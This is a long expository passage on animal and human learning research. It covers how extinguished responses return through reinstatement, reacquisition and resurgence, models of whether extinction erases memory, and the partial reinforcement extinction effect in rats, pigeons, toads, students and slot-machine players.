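Reinstatement is the return of an extinguished response after the reinforcer or shock occurs alone (Rescorla and Heth, 1975, cited in Milad and Quirk). For example, an animal learns to fear a cue paired with a shock, then goes through extinction. The experimenter next delivers the shock without the cue. When the cue later appears, the animal fears it again, even though the experimenter has not paired the cue with the shock since extinction began.

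Pavlov had seen something similar with dogs. Giving the food or acid alone brought an extinguished response back sooner than waiting did. Giving it once was often enough if extinction had been slight, but after thorough extinction it had to be given several times.

In fear experiments, reinstatement depends largely on the animal receiving the extra shocks in the same place where it later meets the cue. The shocks make the animal afraid of that place, and this fear adds to whatever remains of its fear of the cue.

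The effect occurs in operant conditioning too. Bouton reports that free food can restart lever pressing after extinction or after an experimenter has suppressed it with shocks. Punished responses also recover with time and return in new surroundings. These kinds of return evidently occur not only after extinction but more generally when an animal learns one thing about a response and later learns something that conflicts with it.

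A test of reinstatement needs to rule out the possibility that any disturbance would bring the response back. In Pavlov's laboratory, experimenters extinguished a dog's salivation at the sight of meat powder. The response normally took between half an hour and an hour to recover, but about five minutes after they put weak acid in the dog's mouth, it salivated at the meat powder almost as much as before extinction. Acid had never been part of the training with meat, and some of Pavlov's staff did not believe the result.

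Both sides had reported their observations correctly. Pavlov's colleague Zavadsky found that much of the salivary response returned when he tested the dog 40 seconds after it had stopped salivating from the acid. When he waited seven minutes, hardly any returned. Other disturbances also restored the response, including a touch, a sound and Pavlov's entrance into the room. Pavlov called this temporary return disinhibition. He held that the original reinforcer restored the response permanently, while anything else restored it for a few minutes.

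### Rapid reacquisition

In rapid reacquisition, also called savings, an animal relearns an extinguished response faster than it first learned it. Milad and Quirk cite a 2001 paper by Rescorla for this effect. Rapid reacquisition is the clearest example of the Rescorla–Wagner rule failing.

Fast relearning after extinction is common, but its cause is hard to isolate. Relearning usually starts after a delay, so part of the response may already have recovered spontaneously. The first new pairing also includes the reinforcer, which could produce reinstatement. An animal that responds strongly on the second trial may have learned a lot from the first, or the first may have brought back what it already knew. An experimenter can separate these possibilities only with extra groups, such as one that gets the same reinforcers without the cue.

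Savings also occur when the same response is extinguished repeatedly. Pavlov found that each extinction took fewer trials than the last, until a single presentation without food was enough in some dogs.

### Resurgence

In resurgence, an old response returns when the response that replaced it is no longer rewarded. Benavides and colleagues describe an experiment by Diaz and others in which rats first got food by pressing the middle lever in a row of seven. Then pressing stopped working, and the rats could get food by pulling a chain instead, so they stopped pressing the levers. When the chain stopped working too, they pressed levers again for a while, mostly the middle one and those around it, in roughly the same pattern as during training.

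Unlike an extinction burst, this return happens long after the old response lost its reinforcer, and it is caused by a change in the reinforcement for another behavior. The rats' return to their old pattern suggests that they were not merely agitated by the loss of food, since an agitated animal might press any lever within reach. The increase was temporary, as one would expect when pressing still produced no food.

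Resurgence particularly concerns therapists, who often treat a harmful behavior by withholding its reinforcer and rewarding a better behavior. If they later reward the better behavior less, they recreate the last phase of this experiment.

### What makes return weaker or stronger

Pavlov found that when he continued extinction trials after a dog had stopped salivating, the response took longer to recover. He called this extinction "beyond the zero". In a related experiment, a dog had learned that a touch and a cold stimulus together signaled acid, but the cold alone produced no saliva. After three presentations of the cold alone, without acid, the dog no longer responded to the touch either. These trials evidently had an effect, even though the cold had produced no saliva beforehand. Two animals that have stopped responding may therefore differ a great deal in how soon the response will return.

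Pavlov found that shorter pauses between extinction trials made a response disappear sooner, but this doesn't show that the response will stay away longer. A response that is gone by the end of a session can return later. Quirk's rats lost their fear within 20 trials on the day of conditioning, and ten days later it had fully returned.

The delay between learning and extinction has a less straightforward effect, which depends on when the animals are tested. Johnson, Escobar and Kimble (2010), in *Long-term maintenance of immediate or delayed extinction*, found that rats showed less recovery after immediate extinction than after delayed extinction when tested after a relatively long wait, but more when tested after a short one. This probably explains some of the contradictory advice in the earlier literature, where experimenters compared immediate and delayed extinction at a single test.

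Extinguished behavior generally returns less strongly when the procedure is repeated. Pavlov's dogs needed fewer trials for each new extinction, and the pigeons showed less renewal from one session to the next, even though each session used new pictures. The pigeons' result suggests that an animal can learn something general about such procedures, for instance that when food stops in one place, it will not resume in the next.

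The experiments on renewal suggest carrying out extinction where the response is likely to occur later. Khoo and colleagues draw this conclusion for addiction treatment. Therapists who expose patients to drug cues usually do so in a clinic, and the patients then go home, which closely resembles the ABA design. The rats that underwent extinction where they had been trained showed no renewal elsewhere, so treatment might last longer if it took place where the patients used the drug. Extinction in several places should also help, because a later situation is then more likely to resemble one of them.

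Replacing the old outcome with a pleasant one may reduce the return of fear more than just removing it. Rajagopal and Polk (2024) simulated both procedures in *A Neurally Constrained Computational Model of Context-Dependent Fear Extinction Recall and Relapse*. In their model, fear returned less in new places and after delays if the cue had come with a reward than if it had come with nothing. This result depends on assumptions about how the brain stores fear and safety, and Rajagopal and Polk present it as a prediction for experimenters to test.

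## Whether extinction erases the original learning

An extinguished response can return after a delay, in different surroundings, or after the reinforcer is presented alone, without any new pairing of the cue and the reinforcer. This shows that some of the original learning survived extinction, but not how much. A rat that stops fearing a tone and then freezes at it a month later might have kept all of its original learning or only a third. Psychologists have widely concluded that extinction leaves the original learning intact and adds something that suppresses it, which goes further than this evidence allows.

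The strength of a returning response doesn't show whether extinction weakened the original memory. Responses often return only in part, and *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* takes this as a sign that extinction probably weakens the original memory as well as adding a new one. The review also cites changes in the connections between neurons that look like a reversal of the earlier strengthening. But a partial return could also mean that the original memory is intact and the extinction learning still suppresses some of the response. A strong fear that is partly suppressed can produce the same amount of freezing as a weak fear that isn't suppressed at all. For the same reason, a response that never returns may be gone or just very well suppressed.

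### Two memories and the circumstances that retrieve them

In Mark Bouton's account, a rat first learns that a shock follows a tone and then, during extinction, learns that the tone now comes without a shock. The new memory doesn't overwrite the old one. The rat stores each memory with the circumstances in which it formed, and the circumstances when it next hears the tone determine which memory it retrieves.

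This account covers the main forms of return if time counts as one of the circumstances. A rat that leaves the extinction box leaves behind the cues that retrieve its memory of the harmless tone. A month's delay has a similar effect, because the day of the test no longer resembles the day of extinction. An unexpected shock restores part of the circumstances of training. Gershman, Monfils and colleagues point out in *The computational nature of memory modification* (2017) that nobody has settled what these circumstances are. Theorists have proposed the visible surroundings, the animal's recent history of events and responses, and a set of background details that drifts at random. Without an independent measure of the circumstances, theorists can too easily explain any returning response by saying that they must have changed.

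Brain experiments support the claim that extinction adds a memory. Many involve the infralimbic cortex, a region at the front of the rat's brain. Disrupting this region during extinction training leaves rats more fearful later, according to Lingawi, Chieng and colleagues (2026) in *Backward conditioning reveals flexibility in infralimbic cortex inhibitory memories*. To find out what the region stores, the researchers taught rats to fear a tone and put about half of them through extinction. They then retrained all the rats to fear the tone and gave them a second extinction session of only eight tones, while stimulating the infralimbic cortex of some rats using light and a light-sensitive protein.

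The stimulation made rats freeze less while it lasted, whether or not they had been through extinction before. But the benefit persisted at a later test only in rats that had an earlier extinction session. Those rats apparently had a memory of extinction that the stimulation could strengthen. Stimulation also helped rats that had earlier heard the tone five seconds after each shock, which can teach a rat that the tone means no shock is near. It also helped when the earlier training had used food instead of shock. Lingawi and colleagues conclude that the region stores a memory about a particular tone, and that the rat can use this memory in many situations where an expected event doesn't happen.

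Other brain regions are also involved. *Prefrontal projections to the thalamic nucleus reuniens mediate fear extinction* reports that rats had trouble retrieving extinction when experimenters temporarily switched off a small area of the thalamus. In *Replication study on the role of dopamine-dependent prefrontal reactivations in human extinction*, a pattern of brain activity from extinction training sometimes recurred spontaneously in healthy men 90 minutes later. The more it recurred, the better they remembered extinction afterwards. These experiments are good evidence that extinction creates a new memory, but they don't measure how much of the original fear remains.

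### Surroundings that protect part of an association

The Rescorla–Wagner rule can explain some of the return of fear without two memories. In the earlier example of extinction in a new box, the tone kept a strength of 0.5, which the box's −0.5 canceled. A rat that hears the tone outside this box is afraid again, even though half of its original learning has been permanently erased.

The rule still needs a reason for fear to return with time in the same box. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* supplies one by assuming that negative strengths fade and positive ones don't. At every time step, a negative strength loses a small fraction, ρ, of its size:

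negative strength after n steps = starting strength × (1 − ρ)ⁿ

In the simulations, ρ is 0.002. Over 1,000 steps, the box's value shrinks from −0.5 to about −0.07 while the tone's stays at 0.5, so the rat's expectation of shock rises from 0 to 0.43. An experiment by Hendersen provides some direct evidence for this asymmetry. Animals learned that one cue signaled shock and another signaled its absence. The danger cue frightened them as much after 35 days as after one day, but the safety cue calmed them less.

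The model predicts that if fear returns because the box's protection fades, fear should grow less with time when the test takes place in a different box, where that protection never applied. Nobody had tested this prediction when the model appeared in 2022. One known failure is that the model can't explain spontaneous recovery in experiments that test an early-extinguished and a recently extinguished cue in one session, because the fading protection should affect both cues equally.

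If the model is right, extinction removes more of the original learning when the surroundings do less to protect it. Rescorla extinguished two cues separately and then presented them together without shock, and fear of them returned less afterwards. The model explains this well, because the remaining strengths of the two cues add up to more than the surroundings can cancel, so the rat expects a shock again and unlearns more when none comes. But the model also predicts that combining three cues should work even better, and McConnell and colleagues found that it worked less well than combining two.

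### Inferring which situation holds

Latent-cause models treat the animal as a kind of statistician. It assumes that hidden causes produce the events it observes, and it tries to work out which cause is active. For a rat in a shock experiment, one cause might amount to "this is a dangerous period" and another to "this is a safe one". In the version by Gershman and colleagues, the rat goes through roughly these steps on each trial:

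1. It estimates how probable each known cause is, and how probable it is that a new one has taken over.
2. It predicts the shock by averaging the predictions of all these causes, giving more weight to the more probable ones.
3. It sees what happens and revises the probabilities.
4. It adjusts what it has learned about each cause in proportion to how probable that cause now seems.

If the shocks suddenly stop, the rat is likely to infer a new, safe cause. The trials without shock then teach it about the safe cause and hardly change what it knows about the dangerous one.

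The model produces spontaneous recovery because its starting probabilities depend on time. Each past trial adds weight to its cause equal to one divided by the time since the trial. Suppose a rat has ten training trials on Monday and ten extinction trials on Tuesday. On Wednesday the extinction trials have a weight of 10 × 1 = 10 and the training trials 10 × ½ = 5, so the safe cause starts out twice as probable as the training cause. Thirty days after extinction the weights are 10/30 and 10/31, so the two causes start out almost equally probable and the rat is afraid again.

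Under this model, extinction should preserve the original association if the animal infers that the situation has changed, and weaken it otherwise.

### Gradual extinction

Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, tested this by gradually making shocks rarer. All the rats first heard a tone three times, each time with a foot shock. The next day they heard it 24 times. The standard group got no shocks. The gradual group got shocks with tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the gaps grew longer. The reverse group got shocks with tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so the gaps mostly shrank. No group got a shock with the last nine tones.

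In one experiment, the rats returned after 30 days. In another, they received two shocks without the tone a day after extinction and heard the tone again the next day. The table gives the average percentage of the tone's duration that the rats spent freezing.

| | Standard | Gradual | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay experiment: last four extinction tones | 24 | 30 | 27 |
| Delay experiment: 30 days later | 28 | 22 | 34 |
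| Shock experiment: last four extinction tones | 13 | 26 | 23 |
| Shock experiment: after two extra shocks | 54 | 32 | 56 |

The gradual group received five more shocks paired with the tone than the standard group, but its fear returned less. The number of shocks can't explain this, because the reverse group got just as many. The reverse schedule differs from the gradual one only in that one shock moved from the third tone to the thirteenth.

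After 30 days, the gradual group froze only 6 percentage points less than the standard group, and it looks more successful partly because it had been more afraid at the end of extinction. A day after extinction, it froze significantly more than the standard group. The difference after the extra shocks is much larger, but some of it may come from fear of the box, because the gradual rats were also less afraid before the tone began.

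It is also unclear whether the latent-cause model really predicted the result. Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, report that the original model could not tell the gradual and reverse groups apart. It estimated danger from the share of trials with a shock, which was the same for both. They got the model to work with four assumptions:

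- The rat gives more weight to causes that were active recently.
- It learns more from recent shocks than from old ones.
- Between sessions it settles on the single most probable explanation and drops the others.
- It tends to repeat whatever it did on the last trial.

Although they chose the model's settings to match the results, the model did not reproduce the rise in the reverse group's fear. *Explaining the Return of Fear* proposes instead that occasional shocks keep the rat's attention on the tone and away from the box, so the box does less to protect the original association. Both explanations imply that gradual extinction weakened that association, and the experiment doesn't show which is correct.

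Song and colleagues cite a replication of the effect in people. But Kehoe and White found that rabbits' responses still recovered between sessions when they gradually weakened the shock instead of making it less frequent. Gershman and colleagues suggest that the rabbits may have felt a small reduction as a sudden one, an idea nobody had tested.

### Extinction soon after a reminder

Other researchers have tried to change the original memory by first getting the animal to recall it. The idea came from Misanin and colleagues, who found that an electric shock to the brain removed a day-old fear in rats only if the experimenters had just presented the feared cue. Later experiments got a similar result by blocking protein production in the amygdala, a region important for fear. Many neuroscientists concluded that a recalled memory is unstable for some hours until the brain stores it again, a process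 they call reconsolidation.

Marie Monfils and colleagues tried extinction during this period. *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms* describes how they played the tone once to rats the day after training, then began extinction 10 minutes, one hour or six hours later. When the gap was 10 minutes or one hour, the rats' fear did not return after a delay, in new surroundings or after extra shocks. Daniela Schiller and colleagues reported similar success in people, using colored squares and mild shocks to the wrist.

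The reminder is itself an extinction trial, so it is puzzling that a break after this first trial makes such a large difference. Gershman and colleagues argue that a single tone without shock is weak evidence of change, so the rat infers that the dangerous cause is still active. The extinction trials that soon follow can then change what the rat knows about that cause.

Attempts to repeat the effect have had mixed results. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* cites a meta-analysis by Kredlow and colleagues that found a small-to-moderate advantage of 0.40 standard deviations in people. But according to *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, only a minority of later human studies replicated an early finding that a reminder improves extinction. In one study of 244 people, fear returned whether or not they had received a reminder. *Impact of a reminder/extinction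 procedure on threat-conditioned pupil size and skin conductance* repeated an earlier 18-person experiment with more than three times as many people, and fear returned equally for the cue with a reminder and the cue without one. The earlier experiment had not reported a direct comparison of the two cues, which is needed to test whether the reminder made a difference.

Rat experiments have produced failures as well, and *Memory reconsolidation in aversive and appetitive settings* suggests that a reminder may only make ordinary extinction more thorough. Some later findings fit this explanation better than the idea that the memory is rewritten. In *Retrieval and Reconsolidation Accounts of Fear Extinction*, rats that had received a reminder showed no sign of extinction when tested about three hours later, while rats with ordinary extinction were much less afraid. In people, however, *Dissociable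 memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* reports a loss of fear soon after the procedure. The difficulty may be partly practical. A few presentations of a cue may trigger reconsolidation, while a larger number may trigger extinction, and Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How Fear Memory is Updated*, describe the balance between the two as unpredictable. Such irregular results are weak evidence that extinction can erase a memory.

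### Rewards that come without the cue

All these procedures present the cue and change what follows it. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, argue that presenting the cue without its outcome can't erase the memory, however the experimenter arranges it. In their model, what the animal mainly stores is how often a given cue came before a reward. The animal looks back from the reward to the cue, so they call this learning retrospective. It then works out how likely a reward is after the cue with Bayes' rule:

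P(reward follows A) = P(A came before the reward) × P(reward) ÷ P(A)

Here P(reward) and P(A) are how often rewards and cue A occur. Suppose tones A and B each sound 100 times, and sugar water follows each tone half the time. A came before 50 of the 100 rewards, so the retrospective probability is 0.5. Rewards are as frequent as A, so the rest of the formula equals 1, and the animal expects a reward after half of the A tones.

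If the rewards stop, P(reward) falls to zero, so the animal expects nothing after A and stops responding. But it revises the retrospective probability only when a reward comes, so that probability stays at 0.5. When the rewards resume, the animal soon notices that they are frequent again, and its old expectation returns. This is the model's explanation of rapid reacquisition.

Now suppose that the rewards stop after A but continue after B. None of the new rewards follows A, so the retrospective probability for A falls toward zero. When A is rewarded again, the animal has to learn about it from the beginning.

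Jeong and colleagues tested this in mice that licked at a spout when they expected sugar water. The mice first learned that each of two tones, A and B, was followed by sugar water half the time. The standard group then heard only A, without reward. The other group heard A without reward, randomly mixed with B, which was still rewarded half the time. Once the mice stopped licking in response to A, both groups heard both tones without reward until they stopped responding to B too. Finally, the experimenters went back to rewarding both tones half the time.

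The standard group relearned A within a few trials. The mice that had still received rewards after B relearned A about as slowly as they had first learned it, and 7 of 19 never relearned it (the paper gives this as 40%). These mice quickly relearned B, which had gone through ordinary extinction, so they weren't just slow at everything.

One latent-cause model, by David Redish and colleagues, predicts the same result. In this model, the rewards after B make the situation resemble the original training, so the mouse doesn't infer a new cause, and the missing rewards weaken its original association with A. Jeong and colleagues therefore separated the two tones in time. A third group of mice, like the standard group, heard only A, without reward, for five days. On later days they heard only B, with its rewards, starting more than two days after they had stopped responding to A.

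Latent-cause models imply that by then the mice should have attributed the missing rewards to a new cause, leaving their original learning about A safe. In the retrospective model, every later reward without A should still weaken that learning. The mice relearned A slowly and B quickly, as the retrospective model predicts. A fourth group received its later rewards without any tone and was slow to relearn both tones.

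They also tested whether activity of dopamine, a chemical messenger important for learning about rewards, matters at the moment of reward. During A's extinction, they used light to suppress dopamine neurons for five seconds after each reward that followed B. The mice drank normally, but later they relearned A quickly, as if B had not been rewarded.

The delayed rewards are hard for most other theories to explain. The Rescorla–Wagner rule can explain part of the main result, because rewards after B make the surroundings protect A less. If all cues have the same learning rate, A keeps a third of its strength instead of half. But the rule changes only the strengths of cues that are present, so rewards on days without A should not directly affect what the mouse knows about A.

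"Erasure" may still be too strong a word. All these mice had learned A the first time, so if they had merely forgotten it, all of them should have been able to relearn it. But 7 of 19 failed, which suggests they had learned something further, perhaps that A signals no reward. Lingawi and colleagues note that a cue with that kind of meaning is slower to come to signal the opposite, and some of the original learning could survive underneath. Jeong and colleagues suggest instead that mice that have truly unlearned a tone may hesitate to trust it again, though they acknowledge that this isn't a central prediction of their model. The idea that A had come to signal no reward also fits the third group less well, because those mice never heard A in a session with rewards until relearning began.

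The slow relearning in the fourth group is weaker evidence of erasure. *Explaining the Return of Fear* describes an experiment in which extra shocks without the tone during extinction slowed relearning of the old tone, but also slowed learning about a new one. There was no memory of the new tone to erase, so shocks or rewards without a cue may slow later learning in general.

Some earlier findings conflict with the model. Lindblom and Jenkins used a similar procedure and found that pigeons' responses recovered once ordinary extinction began, but Jeong and colleagues saw no such recovery in rats. Qian and colleagues reported in 2025 that rewards without a cue weaken an established cue more than rewards after a different cue, although in the basic model both should weaken it equally. Jeong and colleagues reply that animals partly treat two cues for the same reward as one, so a reward after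 the different cue also slightly supports the established one. They see signs of this in both sets of data, but they had to add this assumption to the model.

The work appeared as a preprint in January 2026 and has not yet been peer reviewed or replicated by other laboratories. Its conclusion relies mainly on how quickly the mice relearned. A useful test would be to play A in new surroundings after a long delay. If the old response returned, the mice must have kept some of the original learning.

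## The partial reinforcement extinction effect and its exceptions

In the partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE), a response lasts longer after reward stops if it had earned reward only some of the time than if it had earned reward every time. Psychologists usually trace the discovery to Lloyd Humphreys, who in 1939 taught people to blink at a cue by following it with a puff of air to the eye. One group got the puff after every cue and another after a random half of the cues. Once the puffs stopped, the second group kept blinking at the cue for longer.

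In the 1950s Weinstock let rats run down an alley only once every 24 hours and rewarded different groups with food on different percentages of their runs. The rats that had found food less often kept running longer after the food stopped.

This was a puzzle because the less reliably rewarded response should be the weaker one. Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell (2024), in *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, note that the effect challenges many theories that tie responding to the strength of what the animal has learned. One such theory is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, under which a cue that food always follows reaches a strength near 1, while a cue that food follows half the time stays around 0.5. At the learning rate of 0.2 used earlier, the first cue needs about three trials without food to fall to the second cue's starting strength.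 The animal should therefore respond to the reliable cue for about three trials longer, but in these experiments the unreliable cue kept its effect for longer.

Papini, Penagos-Corzo and Pérez-Acosta (2019), in *Avian Emotions*, describe the effect as ubiquitous, with examples from many species and conditions. But Hilton (1967) reported that the few researchers who had tried to produce it in Pavlovian experiments with animals had extreme difficulty getting a substantial or reliable effect, although Humphreys had found it in people with a Pavlovian procedure. Experimenters have since seen it in mice that freeze at a cue for shock, according to *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*.

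### Matching on trials or on rewards

A continuously rewarded group can't match a partially rewarded one on both the number of trials and the number of rewards, so experimenters usually train two comparison groups, one matched on each. Papini and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind in which pigeons ran once a day. Pigeons given a large reward on half their runs persisted longer than those given the same reward on every run, whether the groups were matched on runs or on rewards. A difference in practice or total food therefore can't easily explain the result.

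A fourth group got a small reward on every run and gave up sooner than the pigeons that got a large reward on the same number of runs. Less frequent rewards made the pigeons persist longer, but smaller rewards didn't, so poorer training doesn't always increase persistence.

Matching on runs and on rewards still leaves other differences, such as the time between rewards. Some experimenters have tried to separate this time from the probability of reward, and their results bear mainly on why the effect occurs.

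### Counting responses or measuring the decline

Partial reinforcement often changes how fast an animal responds before extinction begins, which makes it harder to say which of two animals persisted more afterwards. Suppose one rat gets food for every press and, because it keeps stopping to eat, presses 10 times a minute. Another gets food for every tenth press on average and presses 60 times a minute. In the ten minutes after the food stops, the first rat averages 6 presses a minute and the second averages 18. The second rat pressed three times as often as the first, but it fell to 30% of its earlier rate, while the first fell only to 60%.

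The behavior analyst John Nevin prefers the second way of measuring. In *The Momentum of Compliance*, Nevin (1996) compares the response rate during a disruption with the rate just before it, and considers a response more resistant if its rate changes proportionally less. He had applied this reasoning to the PREE in 1988, arguing that continuous reinforcement often produces greater resistance relative to the starting rate for responses that an animal can repeat freely, such as lever presses.

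The better measure depends on its purpose. A therapist who wants a child to stop hitting people cares about the number of blows, whatever the rate was before. A psychologist who wants to know how firmly an animal has learned something has more reason to correct for the starting rate, because the animal may have responded quickly only because the schedule rewarded speed.

The choice of measure matters less when the group that scored lower in training scores higher in extinction. In *Working Memory and Reinforcement Schedule Jointly Determine Reinforcement Learning in Children*, children learned a rule for the order in which to make their responses. During training, children rewarded for every correct response got 74.9% of responses right, while those rewarded for only some got 65.7% right. During extinction, the figures were 51.3% and 58.7%. The partially rewarded children were more persistent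 on either measure, because their accuracy was higher during extinction and had fallen less from training.

*Probability and Rate of Reinforcement* discusses a study in which mice responded more to a 24-second cue that food always followed than to a 12-second cue that food followed half the time. During extinction, responding to the first cue fell from its higher level but never dropped below responding to the second. The original researchers concluded that they had found a PREE. The later paper questions this because responding to the first cue started higher and so had further to fall.

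Running speed at the end of training can also differ between schedules, even in opposite directions along the same alley. *ABA Fundamentals*, a page of research abstracts, describes rats that found food on every run when the alley was white and only on some runs when it was black. By the end of training, they left the start faster and ran faster in the black alley, but entered the goal box more slowly. Whether partial reward had strengthened or weakened their running before extinction therefore depended on where in the alley the experimenter measured speed.

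### The same animal under two schedules

Humphreys and Weinstock compared different individuals under different schedules. In a multiple schedule, an experimenter instead gives one animal both schedules, each with its own signal. For example, a pigeon might peck a key that is red for some minutes and green for others, with food frequent during red and infrequent during green. This design removes differences between individuals, and Nevin considers comparisons within one animal and one session usually quite reliable.

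Multiple schedules often reverse the expected result. Nevin (2012), in *Resistance to extinction and behavioral momentum*, reports that when both schedules are partial, responding lasts longer under the signal that came with more frequent reward. That by itself doesn't contradict the PREE, which compares partial with continuous reward, and Nevin explains the PREE separately by assuming that an abrupt end to continuous reward is especially disruptive. But Hochman and Erev (2013), in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, find that most laboratory studies using both partial and continuous schedules in the same individuals reported that partial reward impaired performance. They list work by Nevin, by Papini, Thomas and McVicar, and by Svartdal, with one experiment by Nevin and Grace as an exception.

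The reversal does not always occur. In another experiment, pigeons got food for every peck under one signal and after a varying number of pecks under another. Most of them made fewer pecks in extinction under the first signal, which is the ordinary PREE, and the difference grew with the number of rewards they had earned in training. But the experiment compared total pecks, which tend to be higher after a schedule that made the birds peck fast.

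The timing of the schedules seems to matter at least as much as whether the same animal gets both. Cohen and colleagues gave their animals one variable-interval schedule at a time, for instance for 20 sessions in a row, followed by a session of extinction. The animals persisted longer after the schedule with less frequent reward. When the schedules alternate within a session, animals persist longer under the richer one, possibly because what they learn under one signal carries over to the other. A pigeon that has often pecked without reward during a green signal and then got food may also be slower to give up during a red one, which would shrink or hide the effect of the schedules.

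### Toads

Experiments on toads in a dry alley gave a different kind of exception. A toad drinks through a patch of skin between its hind legs, so the reward was a chance to sit in shallow water. In *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?* (Muzio, Pistone Creydt and colleagues, 2011), the toads began each trial thirsty, at about 80% of their normal weight, and had to climb a gently sloping alley 60 centimeters long. To withhold the reward, the experimenters raised a metal grid above the surface so that the toads couldn't touch the water when they arrived.

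In an earlier experiment that the paper reviews, Muzio, Segura and Papini gave toads water either on every trial or on only some trials, unpredictably. The toads rewarded on every trial learned to approach the water faster and also took longer to stop approaching it in extinction, the reverse of the PREE. Both groups absorbed similar amounts of water on the trials when they could reach it, so the amount per trial can't explain the difference.

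The reversal is not consistent. In *Learning under partial reinforcement in the toad (Bufo arenarum)*, Muzio, Segura and Papini (1994) gave toads 24 daily trials, with water as the reward on either all or half of them, under conditions that favor the PREE in rats. Partial reward slowed the toads' learning but did not change how long they persisted in extinction. The 2011 experiments also showed no difference in extinction when the unrewarded trials ended in a salt solution that neither hydrated nor dehydrated the toads.

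Muzio, Ruetti and Papini (2006), in *Determinants of Instrumental extinction in terrestrial toads (Bufo arenarum)*, looked for the cause with more comparison groups. One group got water on half of 24 trials. It performed worse in training and stopped sooner in extinction than groups that got water on every trial, whether they were matched to it on number of trials or number of rewards. Another group ran the alley only on the days when the partially rewarded toads got water. These toads found water every time they ran in training, yet they stopped just as soon in extinction as the partially rewarded ones.

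So the unrewarded trials apparently had no effect on the toads' persistence. It depended on the rewards coming on scattered days and on the number of rewards, since toads stopped sooner after 10 rewarded trials than after 30. In rats and pigeons, by contrast, persistence seems to come from the unrewarded trials, even when trials are a day apart.

Toads can show the ordinary PREE, but it seems to depend on trials following closely on one another. Papini and colleagues cite an experiment in which toads persisted longer after partial reward when trials were 15 seconds apart, but not when they were 300 seconds apart. After the shorter gap, the toad may still have some trace of the last outcome when it starts the next run.

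### People choosing between two buttons

Experiments on persistence usually provide little evidence about the drawbacks of partial reward while the reward is still coming. Hochman and Erev measured both persistence and these drawbacks in 24 students at the Technion in Israel. The students made 200 choices between two unmarked buttons to earn points that the experimenters exchanged for money. One button always paid 8 points. For the first 100 choices, the other button was slightly better, averaging 9 points. It paid one group exactly 9 every time, and paid the other group 17 half the time and 1 otherwise. For the last 100 choices, it paid everyone 1 point, which stood in for extinction.

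During training, the students chose the better button 92% of the time if its payoff was steady and 68% if it varied. During extinction, they chose it 3% of the time after steady payoffs and 6% after varied ones. Varying the payoff therefore increased persistence by only 3 percentage points, after reducing choices of the button in training by 24 points. Over all 200 choices, students with the steady payoff picked the button more often.

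Hochman and Erev then tested another 49 students, with the alternative button worth only 5 or 2 points. The table gives the share of all 200 choices that went to the button that was better in training.

| Payoff of the alternative | Steady payoff in training | Varying payoff in training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 48% | 36% |
| 5 points | 50% | 34% |
| 2 points | 51% | 58% |

Partial reward helped overall only when the alternative was poor. Hochman and Erev explain this with a model in which people choose whatever paid best after similar recent outcomes. The pattern also held when payoffs had a 5% chance of switching between training and extinction after each choice.

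Two features of the design limit the comparison with animals. The screen always showed how many points the other button would have given, so a student who had stopped choosing a button still learned that it now gave 1 point. A rat that stops pressing a lever, or keeps to a different one, gets no such information, so the students may have persisted for an unusually short time. The overall percentages also depend on the two phases being equally long. With 1,000 choices in training and 100 in extinction, the drawback of partial reward in the first experiment would have far outweighed any benefit.

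### Partial reward at work

Hochman and Erev found that field research doesn't support the idea that employers get more work by paying bonuses only some of the time, which would follow if intermittent reward made behavior stronger in every sense. They quote similar reasoning from *Introduction to Psychology*, a textbook by Atkinson and colleagues, which linked partial reinforcement to higher performance because people are more likely to continue without reward.

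Yukl, Latham and Pursell (1976) found that tree planters were less productive under partial reinforcement than when every qualifying piece of work earned a reward. Hochman and Erev add that partial schedules did worse even where they paid more on average. They interpret Latham and Dossett's field study of beaver trappers and a field study by Pritchard and colleagues in the same way.

These studies don't refute the PREE, because they mostly measured output while the rewards were still coming. The PREE concerns what happens after the rewards stop, and the textbook's reasoning treats the two as the same. A planter who works less while bonuses are irregular might still keep working longer after they end, but that persistence is of little use to an employer who plans to keep paying them.

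Hochman and Erev suggest that the outcome depends on how tempting it is to skip the work. Planting trees is hard, so slacking off is an attractive alternative, like the 8-point button. In their example, a supervisor wants factory workers to test each unit they make but can watch them only occasionally. If the test is quick, rewarding some of the tests she sees may work well, because workers gain little by skipping one. If the test is demanding, they expect partial reward to backfire. They extrapolated this from students pressing buttons and did not test it in a factory.

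Partial reward can also strengthen behavior during training. Skinner's rats pressed more when he limited their pellets, and the rats in the black alley ran faster than in the white one. The effect during training varies with the schedule, the task and the measure, and it can't be inferred from how long the behavior lasts in extinction.

### Gambling

Slot machines pay out only some of the time, and some people keep playing them through long losing streaks, so gambling is a popular illustration of the PREE. James, O’Malley and Tunney (2016), in *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others*, tested the idea with 122 people, recruited at the University of Nottingham, who played a simulated three-reel slot machine. On each trial they could gamble 3 pence or skip. The machine paid out on 70% of trials for some players and 30% for others, with an average win of 20 pence. Once a player had £10,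 the machine stopped paying out for 50 trials without warning.

The players with frequent wins gambled more often while the machine was paying, but they stopped sooner once it no longer paid. With a ten-second pause between trials, the researchers' statistical model implies that a player of average impulsivity and depression would gamble on about 26 of the 50 losing trials after infrequent wins and 6 after frequent wins. With a three-second pause, the figures are about 19 and 8.

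That is a large effect, but the players with infrequent wins had also had more practice. At these odds, a player needed an average of about 75 gambles to reach £10 on the generous machine and about 255 on the other. The players with infrequent wins had therefore gambled more than three times as many times before the wins stopped, and had more wins in total. The researchers also left out three people from the group with infrequent wins and long pauses, who had quit almost at once to keep their £10. Anyone who quit the generous machine for that reason would have been harder to spot, because most of its players stopped early.

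The experiment also differs from casino gambling. Players gained money on both machines, whereas most people lose money on a real slot machine, and a mechanical three-reel machine pays out on about 9% of plays. Real machines also never stop paying altogether, so someone who plays one for years is still on a partial schedule and has not gone through extinction. The PREE can at most explain why they keep playing through a run of losses.

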